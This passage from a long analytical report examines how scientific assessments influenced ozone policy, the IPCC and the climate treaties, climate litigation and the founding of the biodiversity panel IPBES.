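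| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over northern countries, and DuPont promises to stop making CFCs |
| July 1988 | British shops begin to drop CFC products |
| October 1988 | The Observer reports plans for a "green bill" and quotes Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister |
| March 1989 | The European Community's members agree to a ban, and a conference in London urges faster action |

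The British government resisted strict controls for at least two years after British scientists discovered the ozone hole, so scientific excellence alone was not enough to persuade it. Haas's theory can explain the delay, because it predicts that experts will have influence when they have access to officials, and the national review group did not report until 1987. Haas also expected other governments to follow the United States and DuPont. Britain resisted American pressure for well over a year after November 1986, but changed its position within about seven months of DuPont's announcement. This timing fits what he expected of DuPont's influence better than what he expected of the United States'.

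Britain's demand for a stricter treaty fits Falkner's theory equally well. Once DuPont had decided to leave the CFC business, ICI had to compete for the market in substitutes and had less reason to want its government to defend the old products. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, the prospect of substitutes lowered the cost of controls, while the Trends Panel's findings showed that Britain was more vulnerable to ozone loss than previously known. Barrett's trade rule explains little of the change, since it gave Britain a reason to be in the treaty but not to demand a stricter one.

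Grundmann gives the most weight to public concern. He accepts that governments used the assessments to justify controls, but doubts that the assessments were the main reason for them. He thinks a network of campaigners, including scientists who openly argued for regulation, had more influence. The United States sent scientists abroad to make the case, and its ambassadors lobbied for strict rules. In Britain, the campaign of early 1987 irritated the government but did not change its position. That change came shortly after the shops' decisions in the summer of 1988. This suggests that public pressure worked better once there was evidence of ozone loss over Britain's latitudes.

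West Germany is a problem for this explanation. Grundmann found only two reports on ozone in the German press in the weeks before the Montreal conference, compared with eight in the New York Times alone. Yet by May 1987 West Germany was aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000, so by this measure government policy was ahead of press coverage.

The European position in 1987 was also partly an accident of procedure. According to a note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers prepared its position, and Britain was not among them at the time. This smaller group could support stricter controls than Britain wanted, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. The Community's concession that spring probably came before any change of mind in the British government, and so was not caused by one.

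The dates show that neither the discovery of the hole nor the American campaign was enough to change British policy. They cannot separate the influence of the new findings from that of ICI's plans, because either could explain a change in 1988. British government papers might, if they show whether officials relied more on the review group or on the company. For now, the most likely explanation is that the findings made controls harder to oppose, while substitutes reduced their cost.

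### Keeping experts away from governments

Haas's later work deals with how to organise advice. In 2004 he wrote about "usable knowledge", which is accurate and in a form politicians can act on. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* sets out his conditions. Users must see the knowledge as authoritative and legitimate, which means the body that produces it must be insulated from political interference. On this view a panel's influence comes from its independence, so governments that tighten their control over it make it less useful to themselves.

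Haas was sceptical of the IPCC. Its member governments elect its chair, which allows them to keep out people who might lead an epistemic community effectively. He regarded the panel as an attempt by governments to regain control of scientists who had pushed climate change up the agenda too quickly. In 1996, the political scientist Matthew Paterson had described the same panel as "the epistemic community at its most organised". The concept is hard to apply if two informed observers can disagree about whether a body is an epistemic community or a restraint on one.

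Insulation would mean that governments neither choose a panel's leaders nor negotiate its conclusions. The ozone panels meet part of this standard because their advice reaches the parties without political editing, unlike that of panels whose member governments approve the summaries line by line. Haas's argument implies that better-insulated panels will have more influence, other things being equal, but the ozone panels also had an easier problem and a treaty already in place when they gave their advice.

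*Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* questions whether a lack of independence was ever the main obstacle. By the mid-1980s, before the IPCC existed, climate scientists had defined the problem, proposed policies and identified points for negotiation. This is most of what an epistemic community does, according to the theory, yet governments still rejected their proposals. The chapter attributes the theory's difficulty with this case to Haas's belief that better knowledge improves politics. If it did so reliably, the IPCC's reports should have convinced governments that a strong agreement was in their interest.

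As early as 1990, Haas listed the obstacles to action on climate change as American reluctance, the cost of cutting emissions and the unequal distribution of that cost among states. Cost is also one of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two variables. If high costs explain why experts had less success with climate, lower costs probably explain part of their success with ozone, so the experts deserve less credit for it.

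There is also an argument for involving governments in assessments. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation whose views Parson reports, holds that the main interested parties must help to frame a problem, or it won't be defined in a way that politics can solve. Some of the ozone record supports him. Japan questioned the Würzburg comparison because no Japanese scientist had taken part, and DuPont accepted the findings of a panel that included its own adviser. Neither case required governments to edit the text. A panel could therefore draw its experts from many countries and let governments suggest questions, while leaving the conclusions to the experts. But states would find its summary easier to dismiss than one whose wording their own delegates had approved.

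## The IPCC and the climate treaties, 1985 to 2026

The IPCC's member governments approve every line of its summaries, which is nearly the opposite of the insulation Haas recommended. Since 1990 the IPCC has become steadily more certain that people are warming the climate, and states have concluded three very different treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 (UNFCCC) set a weak aim for emissions, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let every country choose its own target. If scientific consensus reliably produced binding rules, the rules should have become stricter as the IPCC became more certain.

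### Why governments wanted their own panel

Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat, and people add to them mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. In October 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history. They also suggested a small task force that could, if necessary, start considering a treaty. The participants spoke only for themselves and came mostly from developed countries, according to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), a history based partly on interviews with the people involved.

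Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted to go straight to a treaty, as he had just done with ozone. Agrawala thinks the science would have supported one, because by 1985 climate research was probably at least as solid as ozone research had been when states signed the Vienna Convention. But no group of influential governments was asking for a climate treaty, and serious cuts in emissions would have affected every economy's energy supply.

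In July 1986, UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific unions appointed six experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. One of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said the group had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to any government, so few officials knew what it was doing.

Tolba had also written to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, and his letter started an argument in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department had tried, without much success, to promote its own assessment at Villach. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. All of them could accept an assessment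 run by governments, which would bring in official experts, give the White House more time, and might make a treaty easier to negotiate later. In June 1987 the WMO's executive council, under strong American influence, asked for such a body, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988.

The WMO decided to create the IPCC a year before the Toronto conference of June 1988, which called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. The Toronto call may have drawn attention to the new panel, but it was not the reason for creating it. That explanation is nevertheless popular, and Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who took part in the conference, wrote in 1989 that Toronto had given impetus to the formation of the IPCC.

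A literature review for the US funder Open Philanthropy says the IPCC's purpose was to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. That was one motive, but Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chair, was also concerned that developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and officials had played no part. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, accepts both motives but treats American politics as decisive.

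As with the UN committee on atomic radiation in 1955, there is good evidence that some officials wanted a panel in order to delay a treaty, but little evidence that the panel did delay one, since no coalition of governments was ready to negotiate it.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and ways of limiting it (mitigation). About every five to eight years, each group produces a report, and the IPCC then combines the three in a shorter synthesis. It also writes special reports on narrower subjects.

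Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau, an elected committee of scientists, chooses the authors for their expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. The authors do not vote on their conclusions. They express any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, each of which stands for a range of probability (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

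IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. More than 700 authors worked on the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023. The full text was about 8,000 pages long, and the summary of the synthesis report was 34 pages.

Delegates then meet to approve each working group's summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them, so they have much more control over the few dozen pages that ministers may read than over the thousands of pages in the chapters.

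Approval can be chaotic. When governments adopted the first assessment in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, the meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other around the podium, according to a British diplomat quoted by Agrawala. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate, and delegates spent hours on the wording before settling on a "discernible" human influence. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary. The figures were accurate and stayed in the full report, but some governments feared that rivals would use them in the treaty talks.

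The procedure therefore slows the IPCC and makes its conclusions less clear. Agrawala found them vaguer than those of the expert meetings of the 1980s, but easier to defend. In 1987, for example, participants in two workshops proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade, a figure that depended on a value judgement about how much change people should tolerate. Agrawala suggested letting a large majority of governments approve the summaries, so that one or two could not block them, but the IPCC still requires consensus.

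In return, approval produces what *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) calls a politically legitimised consensus, which negotiators under the climate convention do not usually question. The meetings also teach officials about climate change. States outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, filled only 14 seats at the IPCC's first session in 1988, but 48 such states attended in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks on the 1992 convention, thought that what officials learned had made governments more willing to negotiate.

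### A first report and a treaty without limits

In December 1988 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Malta, that asked the IPCC to recommend what a climate convention might contain. For its first two years the panel therefore both assessed the science and prepared a treaty. The United States chaired the working group on responses and, according to *Origin and Design*, used the position to argue that its own policies were working and that no further action was urgent. The group still drew up possible elements of a convention, and Ripert said this saved the negotiators from starting from scratch.

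Preparations for a climate treaty were under way before the IPCC issued its first report. The heads of the WMO and UNEP had set up a task force on a climate convention, which included three IPCC experts and first met in October 1989. The IPCC's first assessment followed in August 1990, so it cannot have put a treaty on the agenda, though it could still influence how quickly governments negotiated and what they agreed.

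The 1990 report predicted that, without emission controls, the world would warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. The warming so far matched what models predicted, but natural variation could also have caused it, so the report did not claim to have detected a human effect. It expected clear proof to take a decade or more. It also calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 per cent.

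Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC, in which few developing countries had yet taken part, and argued that a subject so closely tied to economic development was not purely technical. They wanted the UN General Assembly to run the treaty talks, and the United States eventually agreed. In December 1990 the Assembly gave the job to a new Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, and from then on the IPCC's role was to advise a separate negotiating body.

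The committee first met in February 1991 and finished in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where more than 150 states signed the UNFCCC. The treaty's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not define that level. The United States had refused a binding target, and the treaty set only a non-binding aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

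The climate convention fell further short of the scientific assessment than the ozone rules did, where even the first limits required a large cut. The IPCC's figure for the cut in carbon dioxide emissions was over 60 per cent, but the convention set no goal for developed countries to reduce emissions below 1990 levels.

The convention's binding duties were mostly about information. Every party had to publish an inventory of its emissions using comparable methods, and the IPCC, working with the OECD, supplied those methods. Agrawala treats this as a model case of an assessment directly informing decisions.

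Ripert, a diplomat who had chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Agrawala gives this weight because Ripert was not a scientist with a stake in the panel, though his role as chair means he was not an outsider either. Governments were also under pressure to have something to sign by the Rio summit. The IPCC probably brought more countries into the talks and helped them finish on time, but there is little sign that it made the terms stricter.

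### Kyoto and the order of events

The convention required its parties to review, at their first annual conference, whether developed countries had promised enough. They met in Berlin in March and April 1995, decided that these promises were inadequate, and set a 1997 deadline for negotiating numerical limits on developed countries' emissions. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

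The IPCC completed its second assessment in December 1995, eight months after the Berlin meeting. The panel had supplied a special report before the meeting, but the assessment's best-known finding, that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, came too late to explain the decision to negotiate. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Ripert, had complained in 1994 that the panel was too slow. He had wanted the results of an IPCC workshop on the convention's objective for the August session, but the workshop had slipped from April to October. He said the IPCC had helped to create the convention and now would not feed it, which he called "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome".

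The case that the second assessment influenced the legal form of the new agreement is stronger. The Berlin Mandate had left open whether the limits would be binding. In July 1996 Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, endorsed the IPCC's findings and for the first time supported binding targets. Agrawala quotes him as wanting to "put the science behind us". An official who already favours a treaty has reason to cite a report that supports it, so the assessment may have been more of an opportunity for the change than its cause. Even so, it made the new American position easier to defend.

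On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any climate protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit developed countries' emissions without also committing developing countries over the same period. The Senate objected to the cost and to the Berlin Mandate's exemption of developing countries from new commitments. The resolution did not dispute the IPCC's findings.

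States adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation*, a history of climate research, calls it "a modest first attempt". National targets ranged from an 8 per cent cut for the European Community to a 10 per cent increase for Iceland. The United States accepted a 7 per cent cut. These numbers came from bargaining and do not appear in any IPCC report.

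The Kyoto Protocol's units came from the IPCC. The protocol covers six gases or groups of gases and converts them into a single total using "global warming potentials", which compare the warming caused by a tonne of each gas with that caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide. It requires values and inventory methods that the IPCC has accepted. In the IPCC's second assessment, the value for methane over 100 years was 21.

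Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane in 1990. Its total was 100 + (1 × 21), or 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To cut that by 8 per cent, the country could emit about 9.7 million tonnes less carbon dioxide or about 0.46 million tonnes less methane. Governments decided how large the reduction should be, and scientists determined how to count it, as with the ozone-depleting potentials in the Montreal Protocol.

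Agrawala finished his history in August 1997, when there was still no protocol, and blamed the delay on opposition in the United States from the fossil fuel lobby. Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol within four months, but he had identified the right obstacle. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

### Firmer science and looser targets

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who wants scientists to build a similar consensus on AI policy, writes that each of the IPCC's six assessments has been closely tied to high-level climate policy, and gives Kyoto and Paris as examples. The full series is less encouraging:

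| IPCC report | What it said about human causation | What governments did next | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could be natural | UNFCCC, 1992 | Binding treaty with a non-binding aim for emissions |
| 1995 | A "discernible" human influence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding limits for industrialised countries |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming | United States rejects Kyoto, 2001 | Limits bind the other industrialised countries that ratify, from 2005 |
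| 2007 | "Very likely" | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Non-binding pledges |
| 2013 | Humans "extremely likely" the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Binding procedures, self-set targets |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate | First global stocktake, 2023 | A call to move away from fossil fuels, with no new limits |

Governments accepted their strictest obligations when the IPCC was only beginning to attribute warming to human activity. In March 2001, two months after the IPCC released the scientific report of its third assessment, President George W. Bush announced that he opposed Kyoto. He gave the same reasons as the Senate and also cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". His administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in June the academy broadly agreed with the IPCC. The policy did not change, which suggests doubts about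 the science had not been the main reason for it.

By December 2009, the IPCC was more than 90 per cent sure that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. The Copenhagen conference that month was supposed to produce a successor to Kyoto. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China and some other countries agreed on a short political text in which states could record whatever targets they chose. The full conference took note of the text but did not adopt it.

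The Paris Agreement turned that approach into a treaty. Each party must prepare an emissions target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, but the treaty does not require it to succeed. Paris therefore binds parties to procedures but not to amounts of emissions. A committee promotes compliance but cannot punish parties, so the agreement also lacks most of the powers of an international regulator.

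American politics explains the lack of binding targets better than the science does. Such targets would probably have needed the Senate's consent, and its 1997 vote had shown how unlikely that was. China and India also opposed international limits on their own emissions.

The table makes the later agreements look worse than they were, because it leaves out how many countries they covered. Kyoto's limits applied to only about 15 per cent of world emissions in its second period, from 2013 to 2020. Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement. A weaker duty that applies to nearly every country may reduce emissions more than a strict one that the largest emitters avoid. Still, greater certainty about the cause of warming did not lead states to accept stricter limits.

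### The 1.5°C report

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable says that people credit the fifth assessment of 2013–14 with informing this goal. The assessment was one influence, and a 2013–15 review under the convention, in which IPCC authors took part, concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit. But small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C since before Copenhagen, and the fifth assessment contained little research on how to achieve it. In Paris, governments adopted the lower figure and asked the IPCC to report in 2018 on what it would involve.

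The IPCC approved the report in South Korea in October 2018. It found that the world would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its coral reefs at 1.5°C of warming, and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

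Two months later the parties to the convention could not agree to "welcome" the report they had requested, because the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait objected. Governments used the report's figures anyway. Within days of publication, Britain's government had asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal duty. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties to the Paris Agreement resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and recognised that this required the 45 per cent cut and net zero around mid-century.

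This is the clearest case of an IPCC figure moving from a report into an international decision and into national law. Contrary to the science-first claim, states chose the goal before the IPCC calculated what it implied. They then used the calculation to make a vague aim more specific. The 45 per cent figure applied to the world as a whole, so no single country had to achieve it.

### What courts did with the findings

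Judges have given IPCC findings legal weight that treaty negotiators did not. In December 2019, in a case brought by the Urgenda foundation, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's fourth assessment of 2007, which reviewed studies of how to stabilise greenhouse gases at a fairly low concentration. In those studies, developed countries as a group cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The IPCC had not recommended that any country do so. The court derived a duty to act from human rights law and used the bottom of the IPCC's range to decide how much the Netherlands had to cut.

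Other judges have been more careful with such numbers. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, holding that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but that the science did not establish a percentage cut for an individual company.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the most important ruling on 23 July 2025, a unanimous advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Nearly a hundred states took part in the hearings, and the judges also met IPCC scientists. The court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change.

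The court then interpreted the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. It considered 1.5°C the agreement's primary temperature goal, partly because of the parties' decisions in Glasgow and afterwards. It also held that states are not completely free to set their own targets, which must represent their highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal. A state that fails to take appropriate action, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, may be committing a wrongful act for which it could owe reparation. A claimant would still have to show a sufficiently direct link between that state's conduct and the damage.

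The court also found that states have duties outside the climate treaties. Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, obliges them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The IPCC's findings help determine how much diligence is required.

The court's advisory opinion is not binding, although national judges and negotiators can cite it. The court also did not set a numerical target for any state. The legal weight of the IPCC's findings in these cases depended partly on existing duties in human rights law, customary law or the Paris Agreement. Government approval of the IPCC's summaries probably helped, because states could hardly object in court to text that their own delegates had accepted.

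### The United States leaves

The US government ordered its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025 and kept its delegation away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, the following month. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In a White House memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump also directed the government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UNFCCC, the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES.

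The United States' departure from the UNFCCC is due to take effect in 2027, and no other state has ever left it. Any member of the UN or the WMO may take part in the IPCC without joining a treaty, so withdrawing from the panel means that the United States stops attending and paying. American scientists can still be authors, since organisations as well as governments may nominate them. If the International Court of Justice is right about customary law, the United States will still have a duty to prevent serious climate damage after leaving both treaties, although it is hard to see who could enforce that duty.

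The United States had done more than any other government to make the IPCC intergovernmental, and had approved the summaries of all six assessments, but it still left the panel and the treaties. In October 2026 a UN report projected about another 1.2°C of warming this century and attributed much of the lost ground to American policy, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, judged in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that November's climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, produced few meaningful commitments, and also blamed rich countries and oil producers.

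### The dispute over the next report

Governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the IPCC should publish its seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. In earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable, according to Carbon Brief.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends at a conference in November 2028 and will guide the following round of national targets. By October 2026 the IPCC had four possible timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

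| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the stocktake ends. Both later options would delay the mitigation report, which assesses how countries can cut emissions and what that would cost.

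India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest supporters of a slower schedule. After an earlier meeting in January 2024, a participant quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC* named Saudi Arabia, China and India as the main opponents of finishing in 2028. Supporters of a slower schedule argue that scientists in developing countries need more time to publish research that the IPCC can use, and that small government offices can't review several long drafts at once. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that the sixth assessment took longer because of the Covid-19 pandemic and an unusual number of special reports. The dispute is not simply between rich and poor countries, since the dozens of countries that want the reports in time include small island states that are poor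 and badly exposed to climate change.

De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some concerns about inclusion were legitimate. The two are hard to separate because consensus gives the same veto to a government that lacks staff and to one that wants to keep an unwelcome report out of the talks.

The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget, leaving the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a 2027 budget at a resumed session on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called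 this "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier warned that all the reports could appear in time only if a decision was made by the end of 2026.

If governments ignored the findings anyway, a late report would matter less than either side implies. Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that supports the faster timetable, argues that the sixth assessment was vital to the first stocktake's calls for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable energy. Bill Hare, its chief executive, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had attended the workshops and answered governments that disputed the findings. But Matti Goldberg, a former convention secretariat official, said faster reports would increase the pressure on governments without changing their basic interests. Governments could also use other sources,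 such as the UN's annual reports on emissions.

### Did the IPCC speed up the rules?

A comparison with the other conventions that came out of the Rio process gives some support to the IPCC's defenders. Agrawala observed that by 1997 public and political attention to biodiversity and desertification had faded, while climate change was still high on the agenda. No other major assessment, new treaty or exceptionally hot summer could easily explain this, so he gave the IPCC part of the credit. The comparison isn't conclusive, because cutting emissions threatened far larger economic interests, and that alone would have kept governments and companies engaged. Agrawala pointed out that industry groups spent heavily on following the IPCC's sessions and attacking its conclusions, which would have made little sense if the conclusions did not matter. The fight over the seventh assessment's timetable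 also suggests that the IPCC's conclusions matter.

Critics can answer that drawing attention to a problem is different from regulating it. Agrawala himself concluded that the IPCC's reports had mostly raised and sustained concern and had done much less to shape governments' responses. Later events support him. After 1997 the panel's findings became firmer with each assessment, but the content of international limits depended mainly on what the US Senate, China and a few other powers would accept.

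The case that the panel slowed the rules is weaker. The White House hoped to gain time by supporting it in 1987, but the first report appeared within two years of the first session and added to the pressure for a treaty. Each assessment also made it harder for opponents to justify waiting for more research, which may be why objections about cost and fairness became more prominent than doubts about the science. The assessments helped by weakening a bad argument against binding rules, but this did not create a majority for those rules.

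Without the IPCC, states would probably still have signed a framework convention in the early 1990s, though perhaps later and with fewer developing countries involved. The Berlin Mandate would probably have followed, because the convention required the review that led to it, and the Senate would have had the same objections to Kyoto. The island states might well have kept the 1.5°C goal as a slogan, but governments would have had no agreed account of what it required. The courts would have lost the most, because judges in The Hague would have had to choose among the experts of nearly a hundred states instead of relying on findings that those states had already approved.

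## Biodiversity: the treaty in 1992, the panel in 2012

Biodiversity is the variety of life, from genes to species to whole ecosystems. States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity at the Rio summit in June 1992, alongside the climate convention, but did not found a biodiversity counterpart to the IPCC until April 2012. The treaty did not need a panel to exist, and because it came first, the reverse of the order for climate, biodiversity can show whether a treaty's rules become stricter after a panel is created.

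### A treaty with its own advisers

The convention has 196 parties, not including the United States, which signed but never ratified it. It aims to conserve biodiversity, keep its use sustainable, and fairly share the benefits of genetic resources, such as a drug that a company develops from a rainforest plant. Its duties are binding but loose. For example, each party must draw up a national biodiversity strategy and must set up protected areas "as far as possible and as appropriate". The text does not limit how much forest a country may clear, so it works much like a framework convention. Some legal scholars argue that its first article already obliges states to halt biodiversity loss. Even if they are right, a judge would have to work out how much each state had to do.

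The convention also created an advisory body on science and technology, which drafts recommendations for the parties' conferences. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise, so the governments that would have to act on the advice also negotiate it. This makes the body closer to a preparatory committee than an independent panel.

### An assessment few governments used

Scientists tried to fill the gap themselves. Hrabanski and Pesche's *From the GBA to the IPBES* lists two large assessments before the panel, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1993 to 1995 and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2001 to 2005. More than 1,400 experts, almost all unpaid, worked on the second. They examined "ecosystem services", the things nature provides for people, such as food, clean water and protection from floods. The information had been requested under three treaties, including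 the biodiversity convention, but the organisers chose not to run the project through governments. This gave them more freedom and let companies and campaign groups sit on the board.

*Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF Project "Millennium Ecosystem Assessment"* (Wells, Grossman and Navajas, 2006) praised the quality of the reports but found little evidence that they had directly affected policy, especially in developing countries. Policymakers had played no part in the process, and many were unaware of it. At the convention's 2006 conference, a surprising number of national delegations seemed not to know about regional studies under way in their own countries. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded that the assessment had influenced environmental policy but very little else, and that it needed to reach people who work on trade, finance and development.

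These verdicts came about a year after the main reports, and the evaluators thought it too soon to judge the project's impact. Still, most governments overlooked the Millennium Assessment, even though it had much of the insulation from governments that Haas recommends.

### From Busan to Panama

The idea for the panel, now known as IPBES, predates the main findings of the Millennium Assessment, although the panel is commonly explained as a response to that assessment's poor uptake. A review summary from IPBES traces its origins to a 2003 meeting in Evian of the G8, a group of large economies. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024), a conference in Paris proposed consultations on a new body in January 2005, two months before the Millennium Assessment published its main findings. The assessment's reception then strengthened the existing case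 for a panel.

Governments discussed the proposal in Malaysia in 2008 and Nairobi in 2009, and agreed to it in Busan, South Korea, in June 2010. They had just missed a 2002 target to slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010. South Korea's environment minister, Lee Maanee, told the Busan meeting that the world might have met the target if the crucial messages had reached policymakers, according to UNEP's *Report of the third ad hoc intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder meeting* (2010). This argument is a pure example of the linear model, because it treats ignorance as the barrier and leaves out the farmers, loggers and fishing fleets who knew what they were doing and profited from it.

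On 21 April 2012, in Panama City, 94 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). *From establishment to operationalisation* (Koetz, 2012) explains that the founding resolution is not legally binding. Joining IPBES therefore does not oblige a state to act on its findings.

### How IPBES differs from the IPCC

The Busan agreement gave IPBES four functions: assessing existing knowledge, identifying gaps in research and encouraging others to fill them, pointing officials to useful methods for making policy, and helping countries develop the skills to take part. The IPCC concentrates on the first. IPBES takes requests from governments and biodiversity treaty bodies, and many of its reports cover a single subject, such as pollinators or invasive species. A report takes about three years, roughly half as long as an IPCC cycle,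 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Biodiversity is also harder to summarise than climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but how much a hectare of drained marsh matters can depend heavily on where it is. *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* argues that solutions must therefore work at a much finer scale than they do for climate, and that the panel needs to involve many kinds of people in framing its questions.

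One result is that IPBES pays attention to Indigenous and local knowledge, meaning what communities have learned about a place by living from it, often over generations. Herders may know that a grass has disappeared from a valley no biologist has surveyed. IPBES has a task force on such knowledge, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, hosts the task force's support staff. The 2019 Global Assessment drew on this knowledge at length. It reported that Indigenous peoples own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and that nature is generally declining more slowly there than elsewhere. It also found that 72 per cent of the indicators Indigenous and local communities use themselves showed deterioration.

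*Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), an external review of IPBES, calls this work a major success. But it also found that 24 of the 25 members of the panel overseeing the science had a background in natural science, and only two had expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge.

### A million species

Governments approved the summary of the Global Assessment in Paris in May 2019. Its best-known finding is that around 1 million species face extinction, many within decades, unless people reduce the pressures on them. Nobody has counted these species, and most have no scientific name. The authors began with an estimate of about 8.1 million species of animals and plants, of which about 5.5 million are insects. In the better-studied groups, about 25 per cent of species are threatened. For insects, which few people have studied, the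 authors used a tentative 10 per cent:

(5.5 million × 0.10) + (2.6 million × 0.25) = 1.2 million

They rounded this down. The result is a reasonable extrapolation, but it depends heavily on the figure for insects, since each additional percentage point adds 55,000 species.

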